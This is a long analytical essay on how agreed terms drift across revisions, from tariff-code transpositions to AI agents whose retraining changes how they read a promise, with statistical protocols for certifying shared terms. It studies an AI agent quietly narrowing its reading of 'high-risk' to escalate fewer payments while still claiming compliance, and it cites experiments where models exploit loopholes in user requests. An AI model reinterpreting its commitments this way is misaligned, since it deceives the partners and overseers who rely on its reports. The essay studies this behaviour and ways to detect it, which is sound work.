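WTO members promise one another not to charge import duties above set maximums, called bound rates. They record these promises using the codes of the Harmonized System (HS), a classification of goods that the World Customs Organization (WCO) normally revises every five years. The next edition takes effect on 1 January 2028. According to WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, that edition adds 428 six-digit codes and deletes 172, for a total of 5,852.

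The WCO's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* match the old codes to the new ones. Electric toothbrushes move from 8509.80, a code for various household appliances, to their own code, 8509.50. Immature soya beans move from 1201.90, a code for soya beans, to 0708.90, a code for fresh leguminous vegetables. The number 0708.90 stays the same while its scope grows, which the OBO Foundry's rule would forbid. A program that looks up 0708.90 will still find it and may apply the wrong duty to soya beans.

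The tables have no legal status. Countries already disagreed about the current code for a few goods, and for these the WCO lists every code that several members supported. It couldn't list all the goods that will move to a new heading for dietary supplements, and countries had classified those goods under various codes. In these cases the revision exposes differences that already existed, as an update to A might.

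The WTO has to restate each country's promises in the new codes. Its *Procedure for the Introduction of Harmonized System 2017 Changes to Schedules* (2016) requires the scope of each promise to stay the same as far as possible. In its example of a split, one code for mandarins and similar fruit became three. A country had promised at most 10% on mandarins, 20% on clementines, and 30% on both wilkings and the remaining hybrids. A computer would generate all 12 combinations of the four old lines and three new codes, and someone would then remove the absurd ones, such as mandarins under the code for clementines. Each fruit keeps its rate. Mergers are just as simple if the rates match. When two codes for photographic plates and film became one, the country had promised 10% on everything in both, so it promised 10% on the new code.

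If the rates differ, the country should normally subdivide the new code so that each product keeps its old rate. Where it can't avoid combining them, the procedure allows four methods. Suppose a country promised no duty on soya beans and at most 20% on the vegetables in 0708.90. It imports $10 million of immature soya beans and $90 million of the other vegetables a year, and charges the maximum. Under the 2016 methods, the 2028 change would have these effects:

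| Method | New maximum | Duty on soya beans | Duty on other vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subdivide the code | 0% and 20% | $0 | $18 million |
| Lowest old rate | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Rate that applied to most of the trade | 20% | $2 million | $18 million |
| Trade-weighted average | 18% | $1.8 million | $16.2 million |
| Simple average | 10% | $1 million | $9 million |

The simple average is for cases without reliable trade figures. The weighted average leaves total duty at $18 million, but soya bean exporters, who previously paid nothing, now pay $1.8 million. A country that chooses any method except the lowest rate must explain its choice and, if the method uses trade figures, supply them for the last three available years.

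Other members can examine each draft and object before the WTO certifies it. If the restatement reduces the value of a promise, the country has to consult and renegotiate under Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It typically offers compensation, such as a lower duty on another product. If the talks fail, the main exporting countries can withdraw promises of roughly equal value. This puts the burden on the country that changes its schedule, even though it may not have wanted the new codes. The case for placing a similar burden on A is stronger if its developer chose to retrain it.

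Converting tariff commitments to new product codes can take years. The WTO's *HS Transpositions* page shows that the latest certified version of China's commitments in the 2002 codes dates from February 2026, after a procedure that began in 2019. Customs officers meanwhile apply newer codes, so checking a duty against a commitment means tracing the product through several editions. This is possible because the WCO keeps the old codes and publishes tables linking them to the new ones.

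Smaller groups of countries can use the same methods. *Transposition of Tariff Commitments Under PACER Plus* (Vallipuram, 2025), a set of training slides, applies the WTO's guidelines to a trade agreement between Australia, New Zealand and several Pacific island states.

### Agents with different definitions

*The Semantic Training Gap*, the 2026 report on an industrial platform whose agents could load different versions of a factory's definitions, gives no measured case in which this caused a wrong decision. Its proposed remedy has three parts:

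- All agents in a session use the same version.
- Each version is a dated snapshot that nobody can alter, so that software can compute the differences between versions.
- Every result a tool returns carries the version that produced it.

The report's experiment tested a different fault, in which a model invents station codes. The model made up codes in 31 of 72 queries with free-text inputs, and in none with a fixed list of valid codes. Such a list wouldn't catch a version mismatch. S4 is a bonding station in the report's aerospace configuration and a tablet press in its pharmaceutical one. If two versions of one factory's definitions reused a code in this way, the list would accept the code from both agents even though they were discussing different machines.

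Sharing a version solves this for stations, because the definitions specify which machine S4 is. It helps less with "high-risk", because A and B could both cite version 1.2 of a written definition, and A could still apply it to different payments than before once it has been retrained.

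## Can a party use retraining to get out of a promise?

Each escalation costs A money, and A's developer decides when to retrain it and on what data. If retraining leads A to classify fewer payments as "high-risk", A saves money and can still truthfully claim to escalate every payment it judges to be high-risk.

The economist Oliver Williamson defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". A party reinterprets an agreed term opportunistically when it adopts a new reading because that reading is easier to satisfy, and presents it as what the term requires.

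### Why contracts leave room for it

A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives several reasons why people rarely manage to write one. Nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes time, and there is little point in including a condition that a court couldn't check. A party may also notice a gap but keep quiet because raising it would reveal something that weakens its bargaining position. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 has no provision for a hurricane that destroys the crop. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input and output.

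In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2016) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman began to study the limits of contracts in 1983 by asking why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. They concluded that an owner decides how to use an asset whenever the contract leaves the matter open, an idea Hart later developed with John Moore. Suppose a power station buys its coal from the mine next door under a contract that fixes the price and tonnage but not the ash content. If ash starts to clog the boilers, the mine can demand more money for cleaner coal, and the station has no other supplier. Economists call this hold-up. If the station owned the mine, it could order the cleaner coal.

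The gap in A's agreement is how to treat borderline payments. A's developer fills this gap every time it retrains A, because training determines how A reads the terms. Unlike the mine, which has to ask for more money, the developer can improve its side of the bargain without asking.

### When a narrower reading pays

Suppose each escalation costs A one unit. A's signing-time reading flags 50 payments in a batch of 1,000, and a narrower reading flags only 30 of those 50, which saves 20 units per batch. (The update in the earlier example also added 10 new escalations, so it would save only 10.) If p is the chance that B finds out and F is the penalty, A gains by biasing its retraining whenever

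20 > p × F

If the penalty is only the 20 units that A saved, A gains on average unless B is certain to find out. If B finds out one time in ten, the penalty has to be at least 200 to remove the gain. Common-law courts seldom impose such a penalty, because they usually award compensation for the other side's loss and generally refuse to enforce a clause that sets a sum out of all proportion to that loss.

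Compensation can still deter A if B's loss is much larger than A's saving. Suppose each missed payment costs B three units on average, after allowing for the review that B no longer has to do. B then loses 60 units per batch, and A gains only if the chance of having to compensate B is below one in three.

That chance depends on whether B notices the change and then wins the dispute. If B notices half the time but can prove that A acted deliberately in only one in five of those disputes, A pays 10% of the time. Its expected payment is 6 units, so narrowing the reading leaves it 14 units better off.

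This model leaves out some costs of a biased update. Retraining costs money, and the developer may lose other customers if its AI gets worse at spotting dangerous payments. The model also treats A and its developer as one party, but a business that rents its AI can change the AI's instructions and usually has no say in how the provider retrains it.

### Why intent is hard to prove

American contract law implies a duty of good faith in every contract. A developer who retrained A to escape the promise would probably breach that duty even if the wording left room for the new reading. But B would have to show that the developer retrained A for that reason.

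Suppose B deals with 100 agents like A and 20 of them are strategic. Every strategic agent's escalations drop after an update. Honest agents' escalations drop by as much one time in ten, for example because their developers have reduced false alarms. B then sees 28 drops, 20 from strategic agents and 8 from honest ones. The probability that any one of these drops is strategic is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 71%

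Civil courts decide most disputes by asking which account is more likely, so 71% might be enough if a judge accepted the figures. It would not meet the "clear and convincing" standard that many American states apply to fraud. The figures are also easy to dispute. If honest updates produced such drops half the time, the probability would fall to 33%. If instead only one agent in twenty were strategic, it would fall to 34%. Nobody has measured either rate for AI agents.

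It may also be unclear whose intent matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a repair shop that pays its mechanics for completed repairs, which leads them to mislead customers about what needs fixing, though the owner may never have wanted that. If A's developer trains it to clear payments cheaply, A's reading of "high-risk" may narrow even though nobody at the company was thinking about B. They call a system "weakly strategic" when it does well by its own reward in ways that partly go against what people wanted. A rule that punishes only deliberate evasion would not cover such a system.

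### Keeping the signing-time reading until both agree

Alternatively, the updating party could keep to the signing-time reading until the other side agrees to a change. B then has to show only that A's escalations have departed from that reading, not why. With the same figures, ordinary compensation is now enough to remove A's gain.

| When A must compensate B | Chance B notices | Chance B then wins | A's expected payment | A's saving | A's net gain |
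|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if B proves intent | 50% | 20% | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| For any departure from the signing-time reading | 50% | 100% | 30 | 20 | −10 |

The second row assumes that B can always establish how the promise was read at signing, which requires anchor cases or a pinned model. The rule does not help with changes that B fails to notice.

It also burdens honest parties. Suppose A's new reading is better, and the 20 payments it drops were all false alarms. If B spends one unit reviewing each escalation, A and B together waste 40 units per batch for as long as A has to keep escalating those payments. A could stop without permission and might owe no compensation, because B would have lost nothing. But A would risk some of the 20 turning out to be dangerous.

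In principle B should agree to the change, since B would save 20 units too, but B may not believe A. If strategic parties propose such changes as often as they would have made them silently, B still faces a 71% chance that the proposal is self-serving. By agreeing, B would expect to gain 5.7 units from honest proposals and lose 42.9 from strategic ones, so it would refuse. The honest party would then be stuck with its old reading unless it could show B that the 20 payments were harmless. Both sides can at least examine the payments.

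Even if B believes A, it can use its veto to demand payment. The change is worth 20 units per batch to A, so B can ask for nearly all of that in return for consenting. The signing-time rule therefore shifts hold-up power from A to B. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one.

This matters because people invest less in improvements if they expect someone else to take the gains. Grossman, Hart and Moore concluded that control should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract do more to raise the joint value of the deal. Their theory supports leaving A in charge of its reading if most of the value comes from A's developer finding better ways to detect fraud, and giving B the veto if most of it comes from the staff and procedures that B has built around a steady flow of escalations. A related model by Philippe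 Aghion and Jean Tirole suggests that an agent has less reason to learn about its environment if the other side has both the right and the knowledge to overrule it.

The main argument for the signing-time rule is that only A's developer can easily compare the two versions. Holding A responsible for any departure gives the developer a reason to make that comparison and tell B the result. The developer can also be paid for improvements through the price, so it doesn't need the freedom to narrow the promise. Clauses that let the parties approve changes quickly would further reduce the burden on honest developers.

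### Repeated dealing and reputation

Most business partners respond to a narrow reading of an agreement by ending their purchases or warning others, not by going to court. Economists call an agreement that depends on such responses a relational contract.

Suppose A earns 15 units per batch from its agreement with B and expects 40 more batches. If it keeps its promise, it earns 600 units. If it narrows its reading of the terms, it earns 35 units per batch until B finds out and leaves. With a 10% chance of discovery after each batch, the agreement lasts about 10 batches on average and A earns about 345 units, so it does better by keeping its promise. With a 5% chance, the agreement lasts about 17 batches and A earns about 610 units, slightly more than it would by keeping its promise.

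Repeated dealing therefore helps only if B has a reasonable chance of noticing. It also stops working near the end of the relationship, because a partner who is about to leave has no future business to lose. Agents that make a short agreement and may never meet again have this problem from the start.

A longer record makes it easier to tell strategic parties from honest ones. If honest drops are independent, the probability that the party is strategic rises from 71% after one update that produces a drop to 96% after two in a row. But honest drops may not be independent, since a developer working steadily to cut false alarms would produce several in a row.

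Reputation among third parties has the same weakness as a lawsuit, because third parties also learn only that escalations fell. If everyone shunned an agent after one drop, 8 of the 28 shunned agents would be honest. An agent also has less reputation to protect than an established company if its operator can relaunch it under another name.

### A trigger that one side could declare

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows what can happen when a great deal of money depends on a vague term, in this case "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and one party controls how it is applied. Both parties were companies run by people, and the dispute involved no retraining.

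OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and its licence covered only pre-AGI technology. The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, used almost the same definition as the Charter, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI said its own nonprofit board would determine when the company had reached AGI (Fortune, 2024). Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces the changes that followed.

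| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | Definition not published | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Revenue share, and rights to research methods |
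| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nobody | Nothing |

Almost every part of the 2019 definition is open to argument, including what share of work counts as "most", which work is economically valuable, and whether a system outperforms a human if it is cheaper but makes more mistakes. OpenAI had the power to settle these questions and an interest in the answer, since Microsoft would lose its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI was given this power because the clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing the technology, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*.

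The profit threshold looks much more precise, but press accounts of it differ. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the older definition. Futurism, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes "sufficient AGI" as something OpenAI could declare separately. On most accounts, OpenAI's systems only had to be able to generate the profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them. According to heise online, OpenAI was heading for a loss of about $5 billion in 2024.

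The parties came closest to opportunistic reinterpretation when OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the strength of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is far from being most of the economically valuable work people do. Some Microsoft executives had thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, and accepted it because Microsoft was behind in AI. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI never made the declaration. If it had, Microsoft could have sued, though the lawsuit would have been long. The companies also needed each other, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power and Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models.

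OpenAI's idea of AGI changed while its contract with Microsoft was in force. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it had once expected AI to become transformative at a sudden moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI arrives gradually, a clause that takes effect when it arrives has no clear start date. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its view to gain an advantage over Microsoft, but a court would have had trouble telling whether it had.

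In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made the verdict matter less by letting Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032, even after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft when the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply. The panel could have stopped a self-serving declaration, but it would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

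A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later the companies dropped the trigger. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took the wording about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

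Microsoft and OpenAI replaced a disputed concept with dates and an amount of money. They could do this because they had used the concept only to decide when payments and rights should end. A and B can't do the same with "high-risk", because a fixed quota of 50 escalations per batch would let A choose which 50. The two companies also had the lawyers and the shared interests to renegotiate repeatedly. After the October 2025 deal, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $135 billion, so harming OpenAI would also have cost Microsoft money.

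### Do AI agents reinterpret terms to their advantage?

The closest evidence comes from tests of single requests, with no agreement between agents and no retraining. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested models that were told to keep as many of their possessions as they could but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, yet when asked what the user wanted, it always answered more than one. It could identify what the user meant but acted on the reading that suited its instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but the Qwen models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually gave more than one object.

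A second experiment distinguished self-serving readings from merely unusual ones. Models played a card game with rules such as "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter H", whose meaning depends on how the words are grouped. Each rule appeared twice, with the payoffs reversed the second time. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50, and a model that always picked the more profitable grouping would score 100. The stronger models tended to score above 50, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest of the three commercial models, but none came close to 100. When a rule had only one reading, the commercial models followed it at least 93% of the time, even though they lost points by doing so.

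A parallel experiment with tax rules is harder to interpret, because many models thought the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay less. They may have believed the other side wanted the lower figure.

These results show that some models can choose a reading because it benefits them, even while correctly predicting what the other party meant. They don't show that a model would do this without being told to pursue a conflicting goal. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and each exchange lasted one turn. In the catering trials by Sajja and colleagues, agents did defect against cooperative partners over many weeks, but the trials measured whether agents broke the contract, not how they interpreted its terms. Neither set of experiments tested whether training an agent to meet a developer's cost targets would make it read terms more narrowly.

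The models that exploited loopholes in Choi and colleagues' tests did so whether the object was cheap or expensive, and whether they had 10 or 10,000. People tend to consider the stakes and who is asking more than these models did. Raising the penalty can deter a party that weighs 20 units against a likely penalty, but it might not deter a model with a fixed habit of choosing the least demanding reading. The tests included no penalties, so they don't show whether it would.

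## How can two agents test whether they still share a term?

B can hold A to the meaning A gave a term at signing only if B notices that A now reads it differently. Smooth conversation is weak evidence that A's reading is unchanged. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared people and language-model agents in reference games, where one player describes an object so that the other can pick it out. About one in five turns between human partners contained wording they shared, but such overlap was rare when the researchers paired up people who had never talked. The agents' wording overlapped heavily whether or not they had talked, because their training had given them similar vocabularies. They did well without working out terms together, so their earlier conversations may be little help if an update changes what one of them learned in training.

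### Certifying a term

Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing each term directly, by comparing how two agents apply it to the same events:

1. Choose events that both agents can observe, such as past payments, and give each one a public identifier.
2. Ask each agent whether the term applies to each event. The answer is yes, no or neutral, and it goes into a public record that nobody can alter later.
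3. Count the events on which at least one agent gave a definite answer (n), those on which both did (k), and those on which one said yes and the other said no (c).
4. Calculate an upper bound, u, on the true rate of contradiction.
5. Certify the term if u is no higher than a threshold τ and the coverage, k/n, reaches a set minimum.

The bound is the Wilson score bound, which dates from 1927:

u = [ p̂ + z²/2k + z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k² ) ] / (1 + z²/k)

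Here p̂ = c/k is the observed contradiction rate, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook upper bound, p̂ + z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), is zero if there were no contradictions, even after only three events. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that Wilson's formula avoids this because it isn't centred on the observed rate.

The certified terms form a core vocabulary. Agents use only these terms when they have to reach the same conclusion, and they keep other terms for exploration and low-stakes messages. Anyone can recompute the bounds from the public record.

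### How many agreements are enough?

If the agents never contradict each other, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²). With a 5% threshold, a term passes after 52 agreements, when the bound is 4.95%. The exact binomial test requires 59 agreements, because if the true contradiction rate were 5%, the probability of an unbroken run of agreements would be just over 0.05 for 58 (0.95⁵⁸) and just under it for 59 (0.95⁵⁹).

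| Contradictions found | Comparisons needed, Wilson bound | Comparisons needed, exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 153 |

Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that a certified term's true contradiction rate is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 5% here. But the guarantee is only approximate, because a term whose true rate is just over 5% has a 6.9% chance of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that exact bounds have at least the stated confidence at every true rate, while approximate ones may fall short at some rates. The shortfall here is small, and Liu and Kott found in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* that the Wilson bound tends to be too cautious for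 rare outcomes overall. Still, seven more comparisons would make the guarantee hold, and that is worth the little extra work.

The theorem limits how often a bad term passes, but it doesn't guarantee that 95% of the terms that pass are good. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) makes the same point about tests for new model versions. Suppose A and B test 100 terms on 52 events each and certify those with no contradictions. Ten terms have a true contradiction rate of 1%, and the other 90 have a rate of 6%. On average, about six of the good terms and four of the bad ones pass, so nearly two in five certified terms are above the threshold.

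Checking the bound repeatedly causes a larger error. If B recalculates it after every few events and stops as soon as the term passes, a bad term gets many chances to pass by luck. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) simulated this with an exact bound, a 2% threshold and a check every five events. The procedure wrongly certified 33% of updates whose true rate was at the threshold, instead of the intended 5%. A test designed for continuous checking wrongly certified 3.3%. When no changes appeared, that test needed 172 events to certify an update, while any valid test needs at least 149, so B can check results as they arrive without needing many more events.

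A's developer could cause a similar error by trying many candidate versions on the same events and releasing one that passes. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 harmful candidates, this procedure released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced that to 3.0%.

### What the simulations found

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour terms. Each run used 400 events for testing and another 600 for measuring disagreement afterwards. The threshold was 5% and the minimum coverage was 10%. Random noise turned 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

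| Difference between the agents | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Terms certified, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Large (random policies) | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The protocol kept disagreement at about 2% by removing terms. In 95 of the 100 runs with random policies, it certified none at all.

The first row shows that the test also rejects good terms. Two agents with identical policies lost more than a third of their vocabulary because noise alone made them contradict each other about 2% of the time. Even with 200 comparisons, a term with a true contradiction rate of 2% has only a 63% chance of passing at a 5% threshold. Real models are noisy too. When Usama and Qadir reran unchanged models with the inputs grouped differently, 0.7% to 0.9% of multiple-choice decisions changed. A threshold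 close to that level would reject almost every term.

### Testing again after an update

A certificate describes the agents as they were when they took the test. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore add recertification, which periodically retests every certified term on fresh, recent events. If the new bound is above the threshold or coverage is too low, the term is removed from the core. They recommend testing more often when models change often. A and B could test after each update.

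A term loses its certificate unless the new evidence supports it. A laxer rule would keep the term until someone found significant evidence of harm. Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules for model upgrades tested on 32 groups of data. The laxer rule released a slightly harmful model in 99.7% of trials, while the stricter rule did so in 2.6%.

Recertification can only remove terms, so Schoenegger and colleagues also outline renegotiation. The agent with more definite verdicts on a term counts as more entrenched, and its reading becomes the reference. If the other agent adopts that reading, the two agents test the term again on fresh events and restore it if it passes.

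In a 50-round simulation of recertification and renegotiation, one agent's use of a term changed in round 10. Without a new test, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. This was still below 5%, so someone watching only the average might have done nothing. But if the whole rise came from one of the roughly 4.4 certified terms, and the agents used them equally often, that term's contradiction rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Recertification removed the term and brought disagreement back to about 2%, leaving an average of 3.5 certified terms. Renegotiation raised that average to 4.0.

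The entrenchment rule works poorly for A and B. If both give a yes or no answer for each of the 1,000 payments, they are equally entrenched, even though only B still uses the reading from signing. Schoenegger and colleagues call their account of renegotiation a sketch and expect practical systems to need something more sophisticated.

Removing a term that fails the test helps less with promises than with conversation. Two agents can discuss a payment without the word "high-risk", but if A has promised to escalate high-risk payments, the failed test doesn't determine which payments A must escalate.

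### A small test on language models

Schoenegger and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, each on 150 content-moderation examples with a different mix of labels. The vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". They tested each term on 120 scenarios with a 6% threshold.

Of the six terms, only "benign" (no contradictions) and "sensitive" (2% contradictions) passed. Disagreement on 50 further scenarios was 5.3% with all six terms and 2.6% with those two. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% represents only one or two contradictions. The experiment shows that the protocol runs on real models, but it is too small to show how much disagreement the protocol removes. The failed terms include "harmful" and "escalate", which are probably the ones a moderation agreement would need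 most.

### A term that passes after losing 40% of its cases

Suppose B still flags the original 50 payments and the retrained A flags its new 40. They contradict each other on 30 of the 1,000 payments, which gives a Wilson upper bound of 4.0% on the contradiction rate. The term passes at a 5% threshold even though 20 escalations are lost.

A 5% tolerance is large when the term covers only 5% of cases. With 1,000 comparisons, the test allows up to 38 contradictions. If the term covers 38 or fewer of those payments, A could stop escalating altogether and still keep its certificate. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that the margin of error should be set relative to the size of the proportion, and this tolerance should be set the same way.

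Usama and Qadir measured a real case of this kind. They trained models to accept 400 false facts, with a penalty for changing other answers. Outside the intended topics, only 5.3% of one model's decisions changed and 7.3% of another's. But 89% to 90% of decisions about neighbouring facts changed, when they should have stayed the same. Usama and Qadir recommend separately certifying any group of cases that matters.

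For A and B, that group is the 60 payments that at least one of them flags.

| Payments counted | Number | Contradictions | Rate | Wilson upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 4.0% |
| Flagged by either | 60 | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| Flagged by B | 50 | 20 | 40% | 52% |
| Flagged by A | 40 | 10 | 25% | 38% |

The term now clearly fails. The last two rows separate the escalations B no longer gets from the ones it never agreed to, so the parties could set a different tolerance for each.

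This repair requires checking more payments. If A and B agreed perfectly, they would need to check about 1,040 payments to find 52 flagged ones, or about 52,000 if the term covered one payment in a thousand. Most of that work is cheap because models do it. If people have to decide who is right, they need to review only the payments on which A and B disagree, here 30 instead of 1,000. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) used this idea to test whether a new model makes more mistakes than the old one. When an update needed human checking, people labelled a median of 327 cases, compared with 2,906 when cases were chosen at random. However, B has to see payments that A hasn't escalated, because the missing ones are among them.

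Neutral answers can hide the problem. Suppose both agents answer "neutral" instead of "no" for ordinary payments. Then only the 30 payments that both flag count as comparisons, and the agents agree on all of them. Coverage is 50%, well above the simulations' 10% minimum. After two such batches, the agents have 60 agreements and a bound of 4.3%, so the term passes. The parties can prevent this by requiring a yes or no for every payment.

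Another option is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If A and B flagged 4% and 5% of payments independently, they would agree on 91.4% by chance, so their 97% agreement gives a kappa of 0.65. An agent that never flagged anything would score 0. However, *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) notes that kappa can be unfairly low for rare terms. In that study, four models decided which requirements an automated checker could verify. Each pair scored at least 0.92 on clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. More prescriptive instructions raised the scores on regulatory text to between 0.55 and 0.69 but didn't bring the models closer to the right answers.

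### Which events to test

The certificate covers only the kinds of events in the test. Usama and Qadir show how much the contradiction rate can rise when the mix of events changes. If no kind of payment becomes more than three times as common as in the test, the rate can at most triple, so a certified 5% could become 15%. There is no such limit for kinds of payment that the test left out.

Two readings of a term also rarely differ on a random event, but a logic solver can find the cases where they do. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models turn each of ten EU legal provisions into a tree of yes-or-no conditions, then used a solver to list every combination of conditions on which two trees gave different results. Even trees with very similar structures gave different results in many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI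 Act bans a system that sorts people by race for law enforcement, a question legal commentators also dispute.

A and B could do the same if each wrote down its rule. Suppose A flags a payment if the account is new and the payment is either large or foreign. B flags a payment if it is foreign, or if the account is new and the payment is large. The rules differ only on foreign payments from old accounts, which B flags and A doesn't. Testing one such payment would reveal the difference, but testing 1,000 domestic payments would not. An agent's written rule may not match how it judges payments, so A and B would still have to test the cases the solver finds.

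*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that suits terms that are hard to define with a written rule. A language model invents cases that comply with one wording of a policy and violate another, and raters judge whether each wording permits the case. The disagreement score for a case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the raters' average judgement from 0 to 1. The score is 0 when all the raters agree and 1 when they split evenly. Scores from simulated raters correlated with human disagreement in the one domain tested. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was failed on policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were. A and B should therefore judge invented cases instead of asking each other whether "high-risk" is clear.

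A and B need hard payments to learn what they disagree about and random ones to estimate the contradiction rate, because hard cases overstate it. They should also vary the wording of the question, since a contradiction that disappears when they reword it may not reflect a stable difference in reading. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku model judged an agent's behaviour unsafe under a policy that said "must not", then safe when the policy said "is prohibited from".

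Two agents can also disagree for reasons other than the meaning of a word. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to follow the same specification disagreed in some scenarios because its wording was unclear, and in others because two of its principles conflicted. Before changing the definition of "high-risk", A and B should check whether another rule, such as a duty to protect customers' privacy, caused their disagreement.

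Agents can also compare how they use a word without asking for verdicts. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared communities of AI agents on Moltbook with communities of people on Reddit this way. It turned each use of a word into a vector based on its context, then divided the distance between the two groups' average vectors by the variation within each group. This method needs only ordinary messages, but as with historical word vectors, a changed threshold for "high-risk" might barely affect the result.

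### Compound terms and larger groups

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol certifies only single terms. Two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" and still differ on "high-risk". Testing the whole phrase avoids this, but an agreement also combines phrases. If A must escalate payments that are high-risk, foreign and from a new customer, and each of the three terms has a contradiction rate of 5%, A and B could disagree about the duty in up to 15% of cases. Terms such as "sensitive" can also mean different things in medicine and politics. Schoenegger and colleagues reply that if only one agent makes that distinction, the term will rightly fail, provided the test includes events from both fields.

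The protocol covers only two agents. Schoenegger and colleagues expect the same logic to work for more, though it would take more tests, since ten agents form 45 pairs. Testing each agent only against the next would take nine tests but give a much weaker guarantee. With yes-or-no answers, if A and C differ on an event, B must differ from one of them. So if A and B disagree on at most 5% of events, and B and C do too, A and C can disagree on at most 10%. Across a chain of ten agents, the limit for the first and last is 45%. Neutral answers remove that guarantee, because A can say yes and C no while B's neutral answer contradicts neither.

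The results also depend on agents judging test events the same way they judge real ones. Schoenegger and colleagues assume that they do, and suggest unannounced tests and held-back events as safeguards.

Even a perfect score shows only that the agents agree with each other now. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes groups of agents whose shared vocabulary drifts away from the task, and every pair in such a group could pass the test. The same could happen to A and B if their developers retrained both on the same recent data. The public record keeps the verdicts from the first test, so new verdicts can be checked against them. If A and B both now say no to 20 payments that both once called high-risk, they still share a reading of the term, but that reading has changed since they signed the agreement.

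## What clauses can keep an agreement working after a party changes?

If a test shows that A and B no longer interpret "high-risk" the same way, they need to know what A owes in the meantime. They can settle this in advance with a clause, and the right clause depends on whether the facts, the trade's usage or A's own interpretation has changed.

### Keeping the reading from signing

The simplest clause fixes the terms to their signing-time meaning for as long as the agreement runs. A payment is then high-risk if the pinned model flags it, regardless of how A's current version classifies it.

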